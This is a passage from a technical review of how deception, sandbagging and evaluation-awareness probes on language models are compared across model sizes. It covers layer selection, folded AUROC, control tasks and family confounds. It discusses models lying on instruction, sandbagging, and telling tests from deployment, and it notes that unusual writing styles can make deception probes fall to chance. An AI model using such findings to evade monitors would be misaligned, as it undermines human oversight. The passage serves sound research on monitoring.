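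The researcher needs something that appears in both the training and test sets and that the probe might exploit, such as the topic, the scenario template or the question. For example, Kumar could draw one random label for each question in his main dataset and give it to both the honest and the deceptive answer. If about 60% of the test answers have their partner in the training set, a probe that recognises questions perfectly would score 100% on those answers and 50% on the rest, or 80% overall. Running this test on all four Gemma models would show whether the wider ones make questions easier to memorise.

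*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) made such an adaptation for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends on the state's position in the reasoning, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels within each position. The control probes use the same penalty as the real ones. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes were detecting more than position. The same design would suit a safety probe whose labels vary with topic or template.

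### Untrained networks of the same width

A researcher can also remove what the network learned, while keeping its width, by giving it random weights. She then runs the same texts through it and fits the same probe. Any performance the probe achieves comes from the input words, the architecture and the number of dimensions.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that an untrained network scored only 3 points below their best trained model on part-of-speech tagging and 8 points below it on a finer grammatical task. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained model and below a rule that gives each word its most common tag. The untrained network preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained model did, so a probe with plenty of data could memorise word combinations.

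Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, varied the width of sentence representations. They multiplied 300-dimensional word vectors by a random matrix to get 4,096 dimensions, then pooled them into one vector per sentence. Accuracy at classifying questions rose from 81.5% for plain pooled word vectors to 88.8%, and to 89.5% with 24,576 dimensions. On film reviews it rose only from 77.3% to 77.4% at 4,096 dimensions, and on one sentence-similarity task the score fell. The random matrix was untrained, so some of the apparent improvement in a representation can come from added dimensions alone, even on held-out items. Wieting and Kiela call the extra parameters an "unfair advantage" and recommend comparing encoders only at equal dimensionality.

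Truth probes have passed this test at one model size. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four types of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 on the trained model. Width and architecture alone therefore cannot explain the score of 1.0. A claim about model size would need the same control at every size, to check whether probes on untrained networks also score higher as the networks get wider.

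### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its final score. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without using a probe, at one bit per label for two equally likely classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block. A label encoded this way takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave it, so a label takes almost no bits when the probe is confident and correct.

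Here is an invented example with 1,200 labels, in which two models' probes end up equally good.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Model A, bits per label | Model B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Next 400 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Last 400 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total bits | | 230 | 510 |

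The final predictions are the same, but model B's labels take more than twice as many bits because its probe learned more slowly. A probe that uses extra weights to memorise items also needs more bits, because memorised items don't help it predict the next block.

On ELMo's input layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). But the code was longer for the control task (302,000 bits) than for the real one (173,000 bits), which correctly indicates that the real task is the one with structure. In another experiment, training the network raised part-of-speech accuracy by only 2.1 points over random weights, but the random network's code was 53% longer than the trained network's. When they compared two ELMo layers, the accuracy ranking changed with the random seed, but the code length ranking did not.

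This makes description length attractive for comparing models of different widths, provided that both receive the same labelled items. Researchers must still choose the penalty and the scaling of the activations, which affect how fast a probe learns. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies description length to how models use the information in their context, not to safety.

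### Probes with equally many weights

Kumar's data include a more direct comparison. For each Gemma model, he computed the principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and trained probes on the top *k* components. At each *k*, all four probes have the same number of weights.

| Components (*k*) | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
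| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The last row is good evidence that memorisation does not explain the near-perfect scores. By Cover's theorem, a probe with 50 inputs can fit almost no random labelling of 1,200 items, yet all four AUROCs are at least 0.994.

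The upper rows do not support a steady improvement with size. The 12B model leads at one component, the 4B at three and the 27B at five. The 1B model comes last up to ten components, but at *k* = 1 it trails the 27B model by only about 1.6 standard errors, if the errors are independent.

Using the same *k* gives each probe the same number of weights, but not access to the same share of the model's information. Principal components are ordered by variance, and the direction with the most variance may have little to do with deception. A small model could represent lying clearly along a low-variance direction, and its probe would then do badly at *k* = 1. Models also differ in how their variance is spread across components. When Kumar analysed the differences between paired honest and deceptive activations, the first component accounted for 16.2% of the variance in the 4B model and 90.2% in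 the 27B model.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* instead reduces every layer to 64 dimensions by random projection, and notes that this measures how much information survives compression. Random projection isn't designed to favour high-variance directions, but 64 dimensions are 5.6% of the 1B model's width and only 1.2% of the 27B model's. Researchers comparing models at equal dimensions should report results for a range of dimensions, as Kumar does, and ideally for more than one reduction method.

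### Learning from a few positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on wider models tended to need fewer training examples, whereas they should need more if the extra weights mainly led to memorisation. They trained probes to detect spam in the Enron emails, using a few positive examples and many negative ones, on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and, for some probe types, 32 billion. They averaged over five random seeds and measured AUROC and the share of spam caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

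Larger models often needed fewer positive examples to reach a given score, most clearly in the range of 1 to 10 examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim call the trend promising but "not perfectly monotonic", and they plot it without fitting a rate. When they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, the 1.7B model sometimes beat the 4B one.

For comparison, the same study found that on Gemma 2 9B, using 1,750 negatives instead of matching the number of positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes with 1 to 10 positives, but made no difference with 50 to 150. Doubling the positives with synthetic emails from GPT-4o mini added 0.026. Choices about the training data can therefore matter a good deal, but mainly when positives are scarce.

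Learning from few examples is close to what description length measures, so this is better evidence for a clearer representation than a single score on a large training set. But the result comes from one easy task, and the probes used one layer per model and the same penalty at every width. Each model also had its own filtered set of emails. Width could also contribute to the result. If many activations each carry a weak sign of spam with partly independent noise, a probe that combines more of them can do better from the same few examples.

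### Is extra width an unfair advantage?

It is fair to object that correcting for width removes part of the difference between the models that the comparison was meant to find. Width is a real property of the larger model, since Gemma 3 27B computes 5,376 numbers per token at each layer and uses them to produce its text. Restricting a probe to 50 or 1,152 inputs weakens it, and nobody would deploy such a monitor.

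This objection succeeds for the monitor claim, because an operator has no reason to discard inputs that improve detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues give their sabotage probes more freedom, with versions that include a hidden layer of 256 units or a small transformer that reads across tokens and layers. The operator only has to fit each probe with the number of labelled examples she will have in practice, since a wide probe that outperforms a narrower one with 10,000 examples may do worse with 50.

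A higher score on a wider model is not by itself a sign that the model has learned to represent the property more clearly. An untrained network with a width of 5,376 is as wide as Gemma 3 27B but represents nothing about deception, and Wieting and Kiela's untrained random matrices improved held-out scores. The representation claim gains support if the larger model's lead exceeds the lead of its untrained counterpart, persists when the probes have equally many inputs, or appears early in the learning curve on identical items.

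The dispute is partly about what "more clearly" means. If it means that a linear probe can recover the property better from the whole activation vector, then greater width is a legitimate advantage, and the claim adds little to the monitor claim. The full-width score is the wrong measure if "more clearly" means that the property stands out along a few strong directions, or that a probe can find it from a few examples. In Kumar's data, the four models are nearly tied on the full-width score, but when only a few components are used, their ranking depends on how many.

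## Choosing the layer and the direction of the score

A researcher can fit a probe at every layer of a model, but she usually reports the result for only one layer. She also decides which end of the probe's scale means "deceptive" or "test", and over which tokens to average the activations. If she makes these choices using the test results, the reported score is too high, by an amount that may differ between two models.

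### The best of many layers

Suppose a model's activations contain no information about the property. On a test set with *n* items in each class, a probe's AUROC then scatters around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((2*n* + 1) / (12*n*²))

The standard error is 0.029 for 200 items per class and 0.092 for 20. A researcher who fits a probe at each of *m* layers and reports the result farthest from 0.5 is reporting the largest of *m* random distances. If the layers are independent, the probability that all *m* distances stay below some value *x* is the probability that one does, raised to the power *m*. The median largest distance is the *x* at which this probability is one half. With 26 layers, each distance must stay below *x* with probability 0.5^(1/26), or 97.4%, so *x* is 2.22 standard errors. With 80 layers, the figures are 99.1% and 2.63 standard errors.

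| Layers searched | Typical best distance from 0.5, 200 items per class | Typical best distance, 20 items per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| 26 | 0.064 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 0.076 | 0.24 |

With 200 items per class, useless probes would typically get a best AUROC of 0.564 on a model with 26 layers and 0.576 on one with 80, so the extra layers add only 0.012. With 20 items per class, they add about 0.04, and both models appear to have a respectable probe even though the probes are useless.

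Real layers are not independent, because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore hold much the same information, and their errors tend to be correlated. With 200 items per class, the typical best distance would be 0.044 if 26 layers behaved like 5 independent ones, and 0.053 if 80 layers behaved like 10.

Selection also inflates the scores of good probes. If the true AUROC were 0.75 at every layer, the standard error would be 0.024, and the best of 26 independent layers would typically score about 0.80. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate data and scoring only that layer on the test set. They can also fix the same relative depth for all models in advance, as in the five-model test on Apollo's dialogues, but that depth may be a poor choice for one of the models.

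### Counting a reversed probe as a success

A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 ranks the negative item above the positive one in 80% of pairs. Some researchers report the distance from 0.5, often called the folded AUROC, which is 0.3 both for this probe and for one with an AUROC of 0.8.

Folding can reverse a comparison between models. Kumar trained probes on his factual questions and tested them on answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. He reports unfolded AUROCs, and the last column shows what they would be after folding.

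| Subject model | AUROC | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.217 | 0.283 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.753 | 0.253 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.147 | 0.353 |

Only the 12B model's probe transfers when measured by AUROC, and the 27B model's probe is the worst. Ranking the models by distance instead puts the 27B model first and the 12B model last.

Folding makes sense if the question is only whether the two classes differ along the probe's direction. An AUROC of 0.147 is far too low to be chance, so the 27B model's activations separate the classes. But for a monitor, folding has the same flaw as reflecting a text-only baseline, because it uses the test results to reverse the scale.

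The choice of layer can also depend on folding. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists the AUROC at each layer for three models. For Gemma 3 1B, the highest value is 0.61 at layer 1 and the lowest is 0.38 at layer 23. Layer 1 is the best layer until folding changes the 0.38 to 0.62, which makes layer 23, near the other end of the network, the best.

The AUROC for Gemma 3 4B also varies sharply between neighbouring layers. It is 0.75 at layer 13 and 0.72 at layer 15, but 0.44 at layers 12 and 14. An unlucky sample of test items would probably affect neighbouring layers alike, so the jumps more likely come from the fitted directions. The study used such peaks to choose layers for its steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A peak this narrow is weak evidence that the model represents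 the property only at that depth.

### A power law for evaluation awareness

Both choices matter in the dispute over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the procedure that later studies adopted. Its main training set contains questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. Each question appears twice, once with the answer that means the model is in a test and once with the answer that means it is in deployment. The probe is the mean activation at the "test" answers minus the mean at the "deployment" answers, scaled to length 1.

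The researchers then scored prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark, with half of the prompts typical of evaluations and half typical of real use. They averaged the probe's score over all tokens of each prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, they fitted the probe at each of the 80 layers and kept layer 23, which had the highest AUROC on the benchmark (0.816).

On the same prompts, a random direction had an AUROC of 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. The random direction is a lenient control because the researchers applied it at a single layer, while the probe's score was the best of 80. But the best of 80 chance results would typically be about 0.576, so selecting the best layer cannot explain the probe's score of 0.816.

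In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues extended the procedure to other models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They built each probe from the same 203 training prompts and tested it on 400 SAD items. For each model, they took the layer that performed best on these items and plotted the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 against model size. The distance rises with size, and they describe the rise as a power law in the number of parameters. They give the individual values only in figures.

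Their selection rule slightly favours larger models because they usually have more layers. Even if no model had a signal, the typical distance would rise from 0.064 at 26 layers to 0.076 at 80. This increase is too small to explain the trend if the larger models score anywhere near the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found.

The choice of models is a bigger concern. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models from four families, but outside Qwen they name only ten: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. The other five may be Qwen models, which they excluded from the main analysis. Two sizes are too few to show the shape of a rise, so the evidence for a power law within a family comes from Gemma 3 alone. They describe the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, as an outlier.

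They excluded Qwen because its smaller models had unusually high scores and the family did not follow the trend. They suspected that Qwen had seen evaluation data in training, and cited earlier reports of such contamination. But the abstract of their forum post about the project names Qwen and Llama as the families they intended to study. A claim that the law holds across families is much weaker if researchers remove a family after seeing that it doesn't fit.

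The law is also of limited use for forecasting, because AUROC's distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5 and so cannot keep growing as a power of model size. Wu and Wei avoid this by fitting power laws to the error, 1 − AUROC, which can keep shrinking towards zero.

### Eleven more models

In June 2026, Archit Manek tested 11 models on the same 400 items in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He used the same training prompts and again reported the best layer on the test set. The depth in the table is that layer's position, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

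| Subject model | Best AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
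| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

Scores in the Qwen family rise, fall and partly recover as model size increases. The drop from 3B to 7B is about three standard errors if the errors are independent, and the drop in the Gemma family from 2B to 27B is more than four. A Llama model with only 1B parameters has the highest score.

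Layer selection cannot explain these patterns. It adds slightly more to the scores of deeper models, so it would have made the Gemma scores rise. The Llama 1B model has 16 layers, the fewest of the 11, and probes that detect nothing would typically score no more than about 0.56 on it. Only Gemma 2 27B has a score in the range where selection matters. If its 46 layers were independent and contained no signal, the best of them would score 0.586 or more about 7% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues scored 0.584 on this benchmark using prompt length alone, so there is little reason to think that the Gemma 2 27B probe detects anything more than length.

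Manek concludes that a universal power law is not supported, and these results count heavily against one. But they don't contradict the measurements of Chaudhary and colleagues, who studied Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and in both its scores don't rise steadily with size. Evaluation-awareness scores could, for example, rise with size within Gemma 3 and fall within Gemma 2.

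The two studies may also report different statistics. Chaudhary and colleagues folded the AUROC. Manek describes his measure as separability "up to polarity", which sounds like folding, but defines the best score simply as the maximum AUROC over layers. If he did not fold, a layer with an AUROC of 0.25 would have no effect on his result, while Chaudhary and colleagues would count it as 0.75. The AUROC at every layer of Gemma 2 27B would show whether folding raises its score.

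This procedure is quite likely to produce reversed probes, because the researchers build the probe from the activations at an answer token and then average its scores over all the tokens of a prompt with no such answer. Manek therefore warns that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean "more like an evaluation".

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the highest and the mean AUROC across layers for 20 models on a subset of the same benchmark. Several of the means are below 0.5, which folding would make impossible, so these values are plain AUROCs. The study includes both instruction-tuned models and base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Four of its model sizes also appear in Manek's study.

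| Subject model | Manek | *Not One Capability*, base | *Not One Capability*, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.755 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.770 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.757 | 0.696 |

The instruction-tuned Llama scores almost match Manek's, so the high score of the 1B model seems robust on these prompts. Gemma 2 9B scores lower than Gemma 2 2B in Manek's study but higher in both columns of the other study. The decline from 2B to 9B is therefore fragile, and the other study has no 27B Gemma 2 model to check the rest of the decline.

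The same study partly supports Chaudhary and colleagues on Gemma 3. Among instruction-tuned models, the kind they tested, the highest AUROC rises from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. The base models show no such rise (0.761, 0.773 and 0.696). The mean AUROC over layers doesn't rise steadily for the instruction-tuned models either (0.483, 0.465 and 0.506). Using the mean avoids selecting a layer, but it is an insensitive measure because layers with AUROCs above and below 0.5 cancel out.

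Whether Llama scores appear to rise with size depends on which models are included. The score is 0.718 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.816 for Llama 3.3 70B, but adding the 1B model at 0.860 and the 3B model at 0.696 removes the trend. These models come from three Llama releases, so they differ in more than size.

An unsigned project post, *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, examines how the comparison is affected by an instruction telling the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment. Both groups built their probes with this instruction. Chaudhary and colleagues also kept it in front of the benchmark prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues removed it. The post reports results on Gemma 3 for all four combinations of including or omitting the instruction at these two stages. Including it while building the probe lowered the best AUROC of the 1B model and substantially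 raised that of the 4B model. The 4B model's best layer also moved from the first to a late one. This choice alone can therefore steepen or flatten a trend between the two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that AUROC on GPT-OSS-20B varied substantially with the template that formats the conversation. They used the default template, which gave the highest peaks.

### Very early layers and direct questions

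Manek emphasises that the best layer moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones. He suggests that larger models may encode the evaluation context more abstractly, which would make it accessible from the earliest layers.

A simpler explanation for the Qwen 14B result is that the probe used the input embeddings, where a token's vector depends only on the token itself. The probe's depth of 0.021 corresponds to layer 1 of 48, and Manek reads the activations before each layer does its computation, so this explanation holds if his numbering is right. In that case, the "test" and "deployment" answers in the training set differ only in the letter A or B, so the probe's direction is the difference between the vectors for these two letters. A prompt's score then depends only on which tokens it contains and how often. The AUROC of 0.754 would be a text-only result,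 not evidence that the model has noticed a test.

Chaudhary and colleagues also found very early peaks. The best layer was layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B, which matches Manek's depth of 0.031, and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. At these layers, the model has barely processed the context. They took the similar peaks as a possible sign that Qwen and Gemma 3 share some architectural or training choice, but early layers could also perform best because they preserve the wording of the prompt.

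Manek checked whether Qwen's scores could come from memorised test items. He gave each model the first 60% of 50 SAD questions and compared its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for all 11 models and no higher for Qwen than for the other families. All the models also found the SAD items harder to predict than comparable items from the same benchmark. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, though Manek notes that the comparison items were not fully separate and that general exposure to text about AI evaluations remains possible.

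In the last column of his main table, the Llama 1B model's accuracy of 50.8% is based only on the 240 items (60%) for which it gave a usable answer. Those 240 items may not be balanced between the two classes, so the majority-class baseline could be above 50%. The gap between the accuracy of this model's probe and that of its stated answers is the largest in the study, but also the least reliable.

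AUROC and accuracy are also on different scales. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.754 corresponds to an accuracy of at most 69% on balanced data, so the fair comparison for Qwen 14B is between 69% and 61.5%. Gemma 2 2B reached 77% when asked, which is probably more than its probe could reach with an ideal threshold (also 69%).

Wu and Wei's truth probes improved steadily with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, so the irregular evaluation-awareness results for Qwen don't show that probes in general fail to improve with size. The irregularity may come more from the benchmark, the 203 training prompts or how researchers build the probe than from the Qwen models.

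### Kumar's style tests

In another set of tests, changing the layer seems to have removed a large difference between model sizes. Kumar tested whether his deception probes still worked when the models wrote in unusual styles. In the system prompt, he told the model to answer either honestly or falsely, in one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic. He collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses per style and scored them with the probe he had trained on ordinary responses.

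The mean AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. The 27B model's probe was almost perfect on ordinary responses but fell to chance on these styles. According to Kumar, the 1B model follows style instructions poorly, so some of the original signal remains, while the 27B model follows them so well that the cues the probe relies on disappear.

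He then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on ordinary responses plus four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC on those was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. He concludes that the worse results for larger models are "entirely a training-distribution artifact", caused by training data that was too narrow.

But this later experiment also includes probes trained only on ordinary responses, as before, and they don't reproduce the collapse.

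| Probe and test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, ordinary training, all eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Later test, ordinary training, all eight styles | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| Original test, ordinary training, the four unfamiliar styles | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Later test, ordinary training, the four unfamiliar styles | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Later test, training with added styles, the four unfamiliar styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

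On the four unfamiliar styles, the 27B model's score rises by 0.498 between the original test and the probe with added styles. Ordinary training in the later test accounts for 0.436 of this rise, and the added styles account for the other 0.062, almost the same as for the 4B model.

Kumar attributes the 27B model's different result to the later experiment selecting layer 34 instead of layer 27. If he is right, moving the probe seven layers changed its mean AUROC under unusual styles by about 0.43.

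The ordinary responses gave Kumar almost no basis for choosing between the two layers. In all four models, AUROC on these responses stays above 0.996 at every layer beyond 30% of the depth. When he resampled the data, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62 in the 27B model, and from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34 in the 4B model. Tiny differences in AUROC therefore decided which layer he used, although the layers may differ greatly once the style changes. Choosing the layer using responses in a few unusual styles, kept separate from the final test, would have tested how well each layer handles such changes.

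The 4B model's AUROC also rose, from 0.542 to 0.993 for the robotic style and from 0.675 to 0.998 for the childlike one, and Kumar does not explain why. The new layer for the 27B model cannot have caused this. Perhaps the 4B model's layer, the responses or some processing step also changed.

The later figures give no evidence that the 27B model is more fragile than the 4B. Kumar did not repeat the experiment on the 1B and 12B models, so their low scores may depend just as much on the layer. His explanation also loses much of its support. If narrow training data were enough to make the larger model's probe collapse, the probe should have collapsed in the later test too, because it was trained on the same kind of data. The same argument applies to the model's obedience, if the 27B model followed the style instructions equally well both times.

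Narrow training data could still be part of the cause if it does harm only at certain layers. Training a probe at layer 27 on data with added styles would test this, but Kumar reports no such probe. His results do support the claim that adding styles helps both models by a similar amount, including on styles absent from training.

He tested the role of the layer more directly when he moved probes from one kind of deception to another. For the 12B and 27B models, he retrained each probe at the best layer for the new dataset. The mean AUROC fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B. He takes this to mean that the kinds of deception lie along different directions, and that a poor choice of layer isn't why transfer fails. The starting values should match his main transfer results, but those average 0.575 at 12B and 0.418 at 27B. Until someone explains this discrepancy,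 the test is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter for transfer.

### Which tokens to average

Researchers can read a probe's score at the last token of a response, as Kumar does, or average the score over the whole response. The five-model test on Apollo's dialogues used the average, and the probes trained on roleplaying ranked sandbagging responses in the wrong order for every model. A follow-up in September 2026 showed that this result depends on which tokens are scored.

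The researcher suspected that the response format was to blame, because the roleplaying data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data consists of structured multiple-choice answers. He therefore replaced each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that stated the same answer. He tried this with two averaging rules, one over the whole response and one over the last four tokens, and fitted a separate probe for each. He chose the four-token window on Llama-3.1-8B, then settled the plan before testing 912 responses on Llama-3.2-3B.

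| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, switching from the whole response to the last four tokens raised the AUROC by 0.356. In the five-model test, the lowest and highest AUROCs for this transfer differed by only 0.116, so the choice of tokens made about three times as much difference as the choice of model.

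The fixed sentence improves the ranking under one rule and worsens it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found that his code had split some training responses incorrectly, and after he corrected this, the difference was 0.395. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from refitting the probes on other training data, and the confirmation covers only one model. In an exploratory test on Gemma 2 9B, the fixed sentence hardly changed the whole-response result.

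These changes may be due to format, but they could also occur because the fixed sentence removes the reasoning that originally made a response deceptive. The sandbagging items also come from different source datasets, and a score based only on the source of each question had an AUROC of 0.946. Even a probe that uses only the last four tokens could pick up this cue.

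## Size, capability, family and alarm thresholds

To support a claim about "larger models", the models compared must have no relevant difference except size, which is almost never the case. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B have about the same number of parameters. But in a study of 31 open-weight models by Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a probe built using Apollo Research's method had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on the older model and 0.89 on the newer one.

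### What changes along with size

Adding parameters usually helps a model remember more facts and follow instructions more closely, so a larger model can lie about more things and lies more thoroughly when told to. More thorough lies can raise a probe's score even if the larger model doesn't represent lying any more clearly.

Models also differ because developers change the training data, architecture and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) from one release to the next, and sometimes between sizes within a release. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B are closely related and have the same nominal size, but the Apollo-style probe scores 0.95 on one and 0.84 on the other.

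Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so "size" can mean either the total number of parameters or the number in use. For example, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion at a time. Across the four Qwen3.5 models in the study, the Apollo-style probe's score has a rank correlation of −0.8 with the total number and +0.4 with the number in use, so the sign depends on which parameters the researcher counts. Four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

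### Thirty-one models from nine developers

Cooney and colleagues started from trivia questions and had a Claude model remove those with wrong or ambiguous answers. Each subject model then answered both under system prompts that encourage honesty and under ones that induce lying, for instance by direct instruction, pressure or role-play. The test set has about 5,000 responses, with 64 prompts of each kind. The researchers tuned the detectors on another 3,000 responses, from different questions and prompts.

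The per-model scores give these rank correlations with capability for the four detectors.

| Detector | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the transcript, including any written reasoning but not the system prompt | 0.71 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the yes/no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" | 0.54 |
| Apollo-style probe | Activations averaged over the response | 0.52 |
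| Unrelated Questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.41 |

The judge, a detector that reads no activations, has the highest correlation. That correlation also depends partly on post-training. The judge scores 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.59 and 0.60 on two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. It scores at least 0.74 on every other model in the ranking.

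The design controls for several factors that could distort comparisons between models. The researchers trained the two probes and the Unrelated Questions classifier anew for each subject model and tuned them, including the choice of layer, on separate data. They set each of these detectors' thresholds so that 1% of responses to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset would trigger it. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of class balance. But the tuning could also choose between a difference of means, a logistic regression and a small neural network, so probes on different models may have differed in how flexibly they could fit the data.

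The test questions also differ, because the known-answer filter keeps only those that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a large one knows those 40 and 40 more. Half of the large model's test would be questions the small model failed. These are probably about more obscure facts, and if a probe has more trouble with facts that a model barely knows, the filter would lower the larger model's score and the study would understate the trend.

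The filter checks whether a model knows the answer, but not whether it follows an instruction to lie. A model may tell the truth when asked to lie, and labelling that response as a lie lowers the score of even a perfect detector, as in *Caught in the Act*. More capable models probably disobey less often, so mislabelled responses could produce part of the upward trend. Cooney and colleagues warn that some of their labels may be incorrect.

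The correlations also concern capability rather than size, so they don't show that detectors work better on larger models. The horizontal axis is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, on which Qwen3.5-4B scores 27, Qwen3-32B scores 16 and Llama-3.3-70B scores 14. The index favours recent models, so it would be about as accurate to say that detectors work better on newer models as to say that they work better on more capable ones.

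### Why 31 models are fewer than 31 observations

Of the 31 models, 11 are Qwen models from Alibaba, 6 are Gemma models from Google and 5 are GLM models from Z.ai. Models from one developer tend to share training data, code and post-training methods, so whatever makes one easy to probe will often make the others easy to probe too. The usual significance test for a rank correlation assumes independent observations, and on that assumption all four correlations are significant (*p* ≤ 0.031).

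Suppose 30 models come from three families of ten, and half of the variance in their probe scores is due to family. For estimating the average score, they carry as much information as

30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 5.5 independent models.

Email research has the same problem. *CyberCane* (2026) tests phishing detectors on mail that includes several rewrites of the same original. Treating all rewrites of an original as one group made the confidence intervals for the false positive rate about twice as wide, which is equivalent to losing about three quarters of the items.

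The loss is smaller when a trend also appears within families, as it does here. A straight line fitted to the 31 Apollo-style scores rises by 0.028 for every 10 points on the index. With a separate intercept for each developer and a common slope, the rise is 0.041. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the corresponding slopes are 0.027 and 0.030. Differences between developers therefore don't create the trend, and they contribute little to it, since the nine developers' average Apollo-style scores have a rank correlation of only 0.19 with their average index. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models from the same developer, which often belong to different generations.

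### Opposite trends within and across families

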